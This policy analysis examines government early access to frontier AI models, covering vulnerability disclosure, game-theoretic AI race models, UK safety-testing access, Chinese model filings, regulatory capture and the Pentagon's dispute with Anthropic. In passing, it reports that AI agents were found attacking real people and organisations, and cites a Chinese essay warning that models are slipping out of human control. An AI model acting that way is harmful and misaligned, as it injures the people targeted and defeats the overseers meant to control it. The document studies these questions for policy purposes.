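Britain keeps its intelligence and defensive sides in one agency but gives the defenders more authority. In 2018, GCHQ, its signals-intelligence service, published an account of how it decides what to do about flaws. The head of GCHQ's defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the senior committee that oversees the process. Information can still move between teams, but someone whose main job is defence has a strong say over what happens to it.

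Separating the evaluators from the operations staff would achieve little if both got the model at the same time. The operations staff could find many of the same flaws on their own and keep them secret until a VEP decision required disclosure. The separation would protect people only if the operations staff got the model after the evaluators, and preferably also after the companies that write the most widely used software.

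That delay would hurt the agency, because some foreign networks would be easiest to enter in those weeks, before the patches arrived. The loss would be limited, though, since the agency would keep its existing tools and still get the model before most of the world. Waiting three or four weeks so that Microsoft or a maker of hospital software can search its own code first seems reasonable, at least for models that are much better at hacking than anything rivals have.

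Someone would also have to check that the evaluation team stayed separate from the rest of the agency. An inspector general with clearance could compare the usage logs that the August framework reportedly requires with the list of people assigned to evaluation, and compare the flaws the team found with those it submitted to the VEP. The public would need to know only whether the numbers matched, not what the flaws were.

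Labs could make the order of access a condition of their contracts, but the government has been moving away from accepting such conditions. According to Defense One, officials were circulating draft language in May on the government's right to use private technology without outside conditions. The June directive also demands models "without delay," which makes it hard to have operations staff wait for access. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms may also make other labs reluctant to ask for such a condition.

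## Early knowledge and races between states

When the NSA uses a new model to search Microsoft's software for flaws, a foreign government can't tell whether the agency means to repair American computers or break into foreign ones. That government may speed up its own work on hacking models to be safe, which may give the NSA a reason to move faster too. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Even when no state wants a fight, the steps one state takes to protect itself can make others feel less safe, and their response can leave the first state no better off.

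The security dilemma is one cause of arms races, in which rival states build up weapons or military technology in response to each other. States may compete to have more of a weapon, such as missiles, or to get a new technology first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing in AI as acting mainly to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human mental work, before anyone else. A government that races in this sense avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors.

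Briefing officials on a new model is not racing by that definition, but it could encourage a race in three ways.

A briefing can reveal how far a state is ahead of or behind its rivals. Officials who heard about Mythos Preview in March learned that an American lab had a better hacking model than any on sale, but not what Chinese labs had, which would take intelligence work to find out. A government can be careful if it discovers that its lead is large, but it may hurry if the lead is small.

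Early access can also give a state a period of exclusive use, such as the 30 days that the June order allows before a lab's other partners get a model. A rival that expects this to happen repeatedly has a reason to want its own period of exclusive use. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an extreme case in which the fear of coming second makes competitors deploy early, however large the shared catastrophe might be.

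Finally, rivals may find out that a state is using a model they cannot get. By May, The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI* was reporting that the NSA already had the model Anthropic was keeping off the market. Chinese officials could learn this from the article but not how the NSA was using the model, so they had reason to assume the worst.

### A race between two teams

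*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of this problem. Several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, with every value between 0 and a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

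The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 minus e, where e stands for enmity. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. With two teams, the equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

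If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety slightly improves its chance of winning, by an amount proportional to 1/μ. Beating an equally safe rival, rather than losing to it, is worth e times s. But the team adds risk to the half of races it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(2e).

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e). More capable teams are more careful because they expect to win without reducing safety.

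If both capabilities are public, the leader has to account for the runner-up, which can overtake by cutting its own safety to slightly less than the leader's safety minus the gap between their capabilities. If the runner-up holds back, its expected payoff is (1 − e) times the leader's safety. The leader is secure when its safety equals the gap divided by e, because overtaking would then leave the runner-up no better off.

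Safety can never exceed 1, so a team whose formula gives a higher number simply takes every precaution. The formulas give these results for two examples:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety at e = 1, μ = 2 | Chance of disaster at e = 1, μ = 2 | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Only their own | Half its own capability | 33% | 78% |
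| Both capabilities | The gap, up to 1 | 42% | 67% |

At maximum enmity, the risk of disaster rises when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8. If each knows only its own, the stronger team is confident, chooses a safety level of 0.95 and runs a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If both numbers are public, the stronger team knows that its rival is close behind, cuts its safety level to 0.1 and runs a 90 per cent risk.

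Public knowledge helps when the teams are far apart. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, a leader that knew only its own capability would accept a 40 per cent risk because its rival might be strong. If it could see that the rival was far behind, it would take every precaution. But in this example the gap is too small for complete safety in three races out of four, so public knowledge does more harm than good on average.

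When there is less enmity and more to gain from cutting corners, as in the table's last column, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Complete ignorance is safest in both examples. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because the researchers had no idea how hard AI would be to develop. Nobody can choose ignorance now, because labs test their models throughout training.

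### When the leader can still lose

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) kept most of the set-up but added luck. How much luck matters depends on what they call decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.2 higher than its rival's, it wins about 60 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 2, 77 per cent at 6 and 88 per cent at 10. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, in which decisiveness is infinite.

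The result can reverse when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In one example with high enmity, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is lower. When decisiveness is low, cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so two closely matched states have little reason to do it. Public knowledge still lets a state that is far behind see that its effort would be wasted, so this benefit remains while most of the added risk disappears.

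Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a historical example. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. The US total passed 1,000 by 1965. Reliable information about the Soviet total might have prevented much of that build-up.

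Sputnik is their example of public knowledge making a close race worse. President Eisenhower had not hurried to launch an American satellite, but after the Soviet launch in October 1957 the United States sped up and followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and never set off a race with its neighbours.

The examples illustrate the logic but are weak evidence for it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the model. Two of them are also hard to separate. Sputnik went up on a Soviet long-range missile in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, so Americans who feared a missile gap had just seen one of those missiles work.

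### How well the models fit a briefing

In both models, either every competitor knows a fact or every competitor is missing the same kind of fact. Neither model solves the case of a briefing, which informs only one side. When Anthropic told American officials about Mythos Preview, the officials learned about their own side, and China learned nothing until the news came out.

A private briefing most closely matches the condition in which each team knows only its own capability. Anthropic's public announcement on 7 April was closer to the condition in which capabilities are public, though it revealed only one side's. If Armstrong's model fits AI, the announcement was therefore more dangerous than briefing officials in secret. If decisiveness is low, secrecy was riskier, because rivals who have to guess may prepare for something worse than the truth.

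Low decisiveness seems more realistic for hacking tools, because getting the best model first did not end the contest in 2026. OpenAI had a model with similar abilities within months. The Chinese model Kimi K3 later completed the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview had been the first to finish, though Kimi K3 succeeded less often. A state that falls behind for a few months can patch its systems and catch up.

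AGI may be different, especially if governments think that the first to build it will win outright. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at Britain's AISI, warned in October that superintelligent AI could arrive within 12 months. Whether or not such beliefs are true, they make a race more dangerous because every small lead seems worth taking risks for. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against hype and cited a survey in which experts gave even odds of AI outdoing people at all job tasks by 2060, an estimate that few people at the leading labs would now call cautious.

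The models also assume that the racers choose the safety level. In the United States, labs choose it and officials can only influence them. If a briefing alarms officials, they may delay a release, as they did with GPT-5.6 in June, which slows the American side. A briefing that convinces them China is close behind could lead them to speed it up. The same information can lead to either response, depending on what officials already believe about China.

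In the basic models, only the winner can cause a disaster. The real situation is probably worse in this respect, because a lab in second place also trains and uses dangerous AI systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed the loser to cause a disaster too, both sides took fewer precautions, because each benefited less from its own caution.

### Britain waits its turn

Britain is one of the closest allies of the United States, so the race models would predict little danger in giving it early access to American AI systems. American labs gave it that access for years. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

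On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times' finding that this was the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations had received access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American labs.

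Anthropic did not explain the decision at the time. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the British government avoided criticising the company, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. At that point, it was reasonable to see the lack of access as one company's decision about one model.

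On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. US officials wanted to review the new models before international partners saw them, according to Kelly (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

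A senior administration official explained to Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before labs shared the models with partners. The official also said that the labs were American companies and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

The policy may have been less new than it looked. AISI could have tested GPT-6 Astra after the Americans but before its public release, which would fit what the official said. But if American officials finish their tests only when a model is about to go on sale, an ally that has to wait for them will test too late for its findings to change the product. Ticong also noted that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though the model was restricted to selected American organisations. Nobody has publicly explained why Mythos 5.1 was different.

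The security reason is sensible for a model that can find unpatched flaws, since each extra copy adds a chance of a leak. It is less clear why a British test would put American systems at much greater risk than tests by dozens of private partners. American officials may have been thinking of British intelligence, which reportedly got access to the first Mythos model through AISI. The official did not say so, and the two countries' spy agencies already share a great deal.

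Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It declined to comment to Politico, but it said when announcing Mythos 5.1 that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners quickly. It is unclear whether the White House made its request before the launch or only after Anthropic had limited access for its own reasons. Anthropic could have inferred what officials preferred from the export controls in June, without an order.

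Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He argued that American officials could see a network of safety institutes led by Britain and dependent on American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the episode a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more capacity than its American counterpart. If Brundage is right, the United States was also giving up some of the best testing available for its own companies' models.

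On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, says that American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. According to Butcher's summary of the Telegraph's story, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, which also covered Google DeepMind's models. Butcher says the White House had "ordered" the labs to stop sharing, whereas Politico and Reuters say it "asked" them to.

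Narayan confirmed the renewed access the next day. When asked whether it would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). He was still "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. It is unclear whether AISI has since received Mythos 5.1, or tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November.

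Britain had gone almost six weeks without access to Mythos 5.1 by the time of the reversal, with no known harm. But the British government learned that its access depended on a decision that officials in Washington could make and reverse without telling the public.

An ally in that position may try to build its own model. RUSI describes plans by British companies, including BAE Systems and Babcock, to design a "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and a European Commission package meant to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Both came before the September request, so it did not cause them. The June order and export controls may have encouraged such projects, but governments wanted independence from American technology long before then. If the projects succeed, they will add competitors. In Armstrong's model, extra teams make a race more dangerous when everyone's capabilities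 are public and the teams care who wins. But the model assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another, so it does not show how much danger a newcomer friendly to the leader would add.

### What Beijing learns before a launch

Chinese officials also learn about new models before the public does, without relying on a lab's goodwill. Every AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that more than 700 models had completed the process by the end of 2025 and that products must display their filing numbers.

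Officials probably learn less about a model's hacking ability from these filings than the NSA learned from using Mythos itself. The rules also control what chatbots may say, and passing a test on forbidden topics doesn't show whether a model can hack a bank. With more than 700 models to process, officials are unlikely to have studied each one in depth. The rules cover services for the public, so they might not apply to a model that a lab uses only internally. China's separate rule on software flaws gives its intelligence services a more direct route to information they could use for hacking.

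Chinese labs also publish the weights of many of their best models, which anyone can download. Any head start the Chinese government gets from a filing on such a model ends at release, when the NSA can download it too. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so the American government kept its advantage for longer.

China introduced its pre-launch rules well before Mythos existed, so they are not a response to American early access. The rules on recommendation algorithms date from 2021, those on synthetic media from 2022 and those on generative AI from 2023. They weaken a familiar argument for racing, that the United States would fall behind if it reviewed models before release because China never would. Graylin and Rosenwasser also doubt that China is in an all-out race, since Beijing discouraged its labs from buying Nvidia's H200 chips even though they were better than the available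 Chinese chips. That is a fair point about the short term, but a government that wants to win a long race might also accept slower chips now to avoid depending on its rival.

The American review could slow the United States relative to China. It covers only closed models, as TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) notes, and most leading Chinese labs would be outside it anyway. The 30-day wait is a small handicap, but it makes the review hard to describe as an attempt to race China.

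The day after America's June export controls, the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download it and run it anywhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the timing was no coincidence. They may be right about the marketing, but Z.ai must have started training the model long before anyone knew about the controls. Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many different models, had also been climbing since late 2024. Z.ai was taking advantage of the export controls, which are a different policy from early briefings.

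The Chinese government and Communist Party said more about AI risk in the autumn. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, exempting technology already published as open source. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the ministry gave preventing misuse as one of its aims. In November an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that advanced models were showing signs of slipping out of human control.

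There is no public evidence that either the export proposal or the essay was a reaction to the NSA's early access, although the American and Chinese governments both now claim some power over where their companies' models go. The essay's warning about losing control would make sense even if no spy agency had ever had access to an American model. The export proposal could be a response to American chip controls or the June letter, or it could reflect a wish to keep Chinese technology from competitors.

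Evidence that early access itself fed a race would have to show that Chinese officials changed course because the NSA had a model, and would not have done so simply because the model existed. That evidence would probably be in secret Chinese documents. Chinese intelligence services surely noticed the news about the NSA and very likely wanted the same access, but it is unknown whether they have moved any faster as a result.

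### From briefings to agreements

Early briefings may also make it easier for governments to agree on limits, because they help officials understand the technology. A government can't check a rival's promise without knowing what to look for, and it can't convincingly reassure a rival about models its own officials have never examined.

The history of missiles gives this view some support. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the American build-up if it had credibly shown how few missiles it had. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. Both sides keep the bargain because it leaves them better off than a race would. But when the rewards of winning are high, the bargain works only for some sizes of the gap between leader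 and laggard. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that the gap matters, because a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

Such bargains require information that the other side can believe. A private briefing gives American officials a better idea of American AI capabilities, but China has no reason to trust what they say about them. Officials would need to share something China could check, such as test results that both sides can reproduce. Deciding what to share would be difficult, because a demonstration good enough to convince a rival may also teach it something.

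Cooperation is easier to start among allies. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an American review agency, set up by law, whose findings allies could accept instead of repeating every test. The countries would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and eventually coordinate export controls. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs a measurement network with ten member governments. Rasser thinks allies are looking for alternatives because American decisions have become unpredictable, and that published rules and court review would help win them back.

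This is a good argument for governments knowing about models early, but only if they share what they learn. Rasser's agency would have to publish unclassified findings, and its allies could examine its methods. In September 2026 the American government used its early access as a reason to make Britain, its closest ally, wait. British officials would have found it hard to recognise an American evaluation they had not seen of a model they could not test.

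The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, may show whether states will share more. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents. They also promised outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

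An alert about an incident is less sensitive than early access to a model, because the event has already happened and other countries may need to look for the same problem. If states can't share even these alerts, they are unlikely to share the results of secret tests. Such alerts should cover events like AISI's discovery in July that AI agents had attacked real people and organisations. Because the Paris Call has no deadline, a company could wait a week or a year to warn its partners without clearly breaking its promise.

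American labs that signed the Paris Call may face competing demands. On 9 October President Trump's new task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to the Straits Times. If Anthropic or OpenAI has a serious incident, Washington may hear about it first and ask the company to keep it quiet while officials secure American systems. The White House gave the need to secure American systems first as its reason for making Britain wait in September. The Paris Call would be working if the company still warned France and Canada early enough for them to protect their own systems. No such case is publicly known.

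## Regulatory capture in both directions

Officials depend on the labs for much of what they know about new models, while the labs depend on officials for contracts, goodwill and sometimes the freedom to sell. Either side can use the other's dependence to influence it. The term "regulatory capture" usually refers to an industry steering public oversight towards its own interests and away from the public's.

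It is an easy charge to make. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian of economic policy, therefore set out a standard of evidence in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a book they edited. Someone who alleges capture should:

1. say what the public interest is in the case at hand, clearly enough for others to dispute it;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
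3. show that the industry acted to cause the move, and that its action plausibly explains a good part of it.

By this standard, a rule isn't shown to be a product of capture just because companies like it or lobbied for it, since they might have got it anyway. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation at all, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth having. A government review of new models could suffer from weak capture and still catch dangerous flaws.

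### How a briefing could win over an official

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because the state can subsidise them or keep out their competitors, and that they offer votes and money in exchange. A lab that briefs an agency can also offer early access or staff, such as the engineers Anthropic reportedly placed inside the NSA. In return it might want lighter rules, or rules that a smaller rival can't afford to follow.

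American agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so companies can bury the agencies in technical detail until groups with less money drop out. Wendy Wagner, a law professor, called this information capture in 2010. Early briefings create almost the opposite problem, because officials hear too little from too few people, but they also end up with the industry's account and nobody to dispute it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for help to the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Public comments can also bring regulators useful evidence, which is the subject of *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), but outsiders can't comment on a briefing they never heard about.

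Capture can also happen without a trade or a misleading claim. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak argued that financial regulators before the 2008 crisis tended to adopt the views of people they identified with, looked up to or knew socially. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that capture need not involve corruption. Secrecy probably makes this worse. An official who meets a lab's impressive staff every month, and is not allowed to discuss the meetings with outsiders, could come to think that only a model's release date is open to discussion, not the decision to build it.

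For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues asked 17 experts how companies influence American AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials work on. Nine mentioned managing information, and seven mentioned officials' deference to the industry's status. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Interviews like these are good evidence of what well-placed people suspect, but they can't measure how much companies changed a policy.

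Early briefings are an obvious way to set an agenda. Anthropic's warnings in the spring were about hacking, and the June executive order's classified benchmark measures only hacking. But Mythos Preview really could hack, and an honest warning would have affected officials the same way as a self-serving one.

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that companies can use safety work, including evaluations, to direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. The August framework partly fits that description because it is voluntary and several labs commented on a draft, but it was the president who decided to make it voluntary.

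### The signing that Trump postponed

The change to the June order before Trump signed it comes closer than anything else in 2026 to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026) says the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch the president sign an earlier version on 21 May. Trump spoke with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks between the night before and that morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump then postponed the signing.

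People familiar with the matter told Semafor that the three had persuaded the White House with help from officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted AI to develop faster. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), which quotes Politico calling it the industry's "latest victory". Tech Jacks Solutions was probably wrong to describe the 90-day review as mandatory, since Semafor calls it voluntary and Frazier and Rozenshtein say the shelved order disclaimed any mandatory authority.

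The policy changed in the direction the callers wanted just after they called, but it is less certain that they caused the change. A source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation", and Trump said publicly that parts of the order might get in the way of America's lead over China. He may therefore not have needed much persuading.

People can also disagree about what serves the public interest. A ninety-day review would have given government testers more time, but it could have kept a useful model from the companies that needed it to repair their software. Someone who thinks software makers should come first might prefer the shorter review.

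The industry was divided too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary vetting. So even if this was capture, it was capture by some companies over the objections of others, including the two labs that had done the most to brief the government.

### Who saw the August framework

The White House was open about its plan to involve companies. Its June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, said that the government would develop the framework with AI developers. That is sensible, because the government needs a lab's advice to write a rule on how to store the lab's most valuable model.

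Reports disagree about how the collaboration worked. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft and sent in edits in late July, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026). Data Privacy + Security Insider, a law blog, says they submitted the edits jointly. Semafor reported before the White House meeting on 4 August that those three and Meta had not seen details of the framework. They may have seen a draft but not the final version. If the three competitors did submit joint edits, they agreed on what the government should ask of them, which deserves more scrutiny than three separate letters would. They could also have worked together simply to save time.

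It is also unclear who attended the meeting. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" were there. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the conversations. According to Axios, the White House said it was dealing with "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft.

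Companies that weren't invited learned about the framework from the press. Nolan reported that some firms working with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit one or what would happen if they did. Semafor reported a wider worry that companies might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Attending the meeting may not have helped much either. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites two people familiar with the meeting, who said some in the industry felt they got little guidance, though others thought this was natural for a framework that would keep changing.

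Officials had an innocent reason to brief only a few companies. Many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), so there was little reason to brief them on the review. This is a weaker reason for withholding the text afterwards, because a company that trains a qualifying model next year will have to plan for the review, and its larger competitors will have known the rules all along.

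In September, 28 organisations from the left and right warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". The cautious wording is appropriate because, although leading labs had a privileged role in writing a policy that affects their competitors, outsiders don't know what edits the labs requested or whether officials accepted them. There is evidence that the industry acted, but none yet that its actions changed the policy.

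### Why the framework leaves out open-weight models

The framework does not cover open-weight models, and it explicitly rules out any interpretation that would restrict them after release. Three people familiar with the policy confirmed the exemption, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The June order had defined covered models by their hacking ability, so the exemption appears to narrow the order's scope.

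The narrowing is hard to defend on safety grounds alone. A lab can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it. If only one kind of model could be reviewed before release, there would be a good case for reviewing open-weight models.

The companies behind open-weight models may have arranged the exemption. Nvidia is a leading American developer of these models, and Mitchell reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the week before the meeting on 4 August. The timing is suggestive, but Mitchell does not connect the exemption to anything Huang said.

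Another suspicion is that the exemption helps the closed labs. Nolan reports the argument that customers may prefer models that seem "government-approved", which would hurt open-weight developers whose models can't get the same approval. Because the same rule supports both suspicions, it is poor evidence that either camp captured the government. The three labs that commented on the draft mainly sell closed models, so in the simplest version of the capture theory they would have wanted their open-weight rivals to face the same delays.

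The administration had also favoured open models for some time, which is close to the opposite of capture by the leading labs. It praised them in its 2025 AI Action Plan. On the day of the White House meeting, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said he wanted American open-source AI to become the world's first choice (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

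Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models because it depends on developers volunteering, and Chinese labs would not. That explains why Chinese models are outside the framework, but not why American open-weight models are, since their developers could submit a model before release as easily as OpenAI can. Officials told the companies that they might add open-weight models later, which suggests that the exemption was at least partly a decision about where to start.

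### The trusted-partner list

The list of trusted partners offers the best opportunity for the kind of capture Stigler described. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A software company on the list, for instance, can build products on a new model before its competitors have seen it.

The government has published neither the list nor the criteria for getting on it. It has a decent reason to keep the names secret, because thieves could use them to find companies that have a copy of a powerful hacking model or an account with access to one. But publishing a criterion such as a minimum security team size for hospitals would not help thieves, and it would let a hospital find out why it was turned down.

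No company is known to have bought or lobbied its way onto the list, so capture by companies is only a suspicion. Officials could also use their influence over the list against companies. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the order could lead to "potential weaponization against companies that have any sort of conflict with the administration", as WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) reports. Anthropic had by then been in conflict with the administration for more than three months.

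### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed some of its terms for national security work but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use the model for anything lawful. The dates below come mainly from court documents and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises an appeals court's opinion.

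| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth tells the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth demands that Anthropic accept similar wording by 27 February |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February to 6 March | Trump and Hegseth declare the company a supply-chain risk; agencies must stop using its products |
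| 26 March | A federal judge in California suspends one of two legal designations |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other |
| 27 August | The California judge rules the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the second by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

The two courts reached different results partly because they considered different laws. Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) explains that the department had relied on a different statute for each designation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the California judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District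 of California, 2026) says of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." The Washington majority thought the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent work that the department considered necessary and authorised under its contract.

The case was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch.

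A customer can reasonably refuse to buy on a supplier's terms. The Pentagon also has a serious argument that a supplier reserving the right to refuse puts soldiers at risk, since they may come to rely on its model in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, but agrees that invoking "national security" should not end a court's review.

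But the government went well beyond refusing to buy. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, notes that the department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement but chose a rarely used statute instead. The government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Amazon and Google are both defence contractors and supply much of Anthropic's computing power, so a literal reading of the ban would have threatened the whole company, which losing the Pentagon contract would not have done.

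### OpenAI's classified contract

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of the president's order against Anthropic. The agreement let the department run OpenAI's models on classified networks for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the agreement also barred using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to independently direct autonomous weapons. Some of the published wording tied these limits to existing law and department policy, parts of which the department can rewrite.

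After public criticism, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI should not have rushed, and the company added firmer wording on surveillance a few days later. OpenAI also said the contract did not cover the NSA or other military intelligence agencies unless the two sides amended it.

With small changes, Carpenter and Moss's standard can also be applied to government influence over a company. It would require a public interest, a shift in the lab's behaviour away from that interest, and government action that caused the shift. In February the government put pressure on Anthropic, but the company kept both of its prohibitions and went to court. OpenAI accepted wording similar to what Anthropic had refused, perhaps because it saw what happened to its rival, or because it was content with the wording. It later got stronger language on surveillance, which suggests that a cooperative lab had some bargaining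 power.

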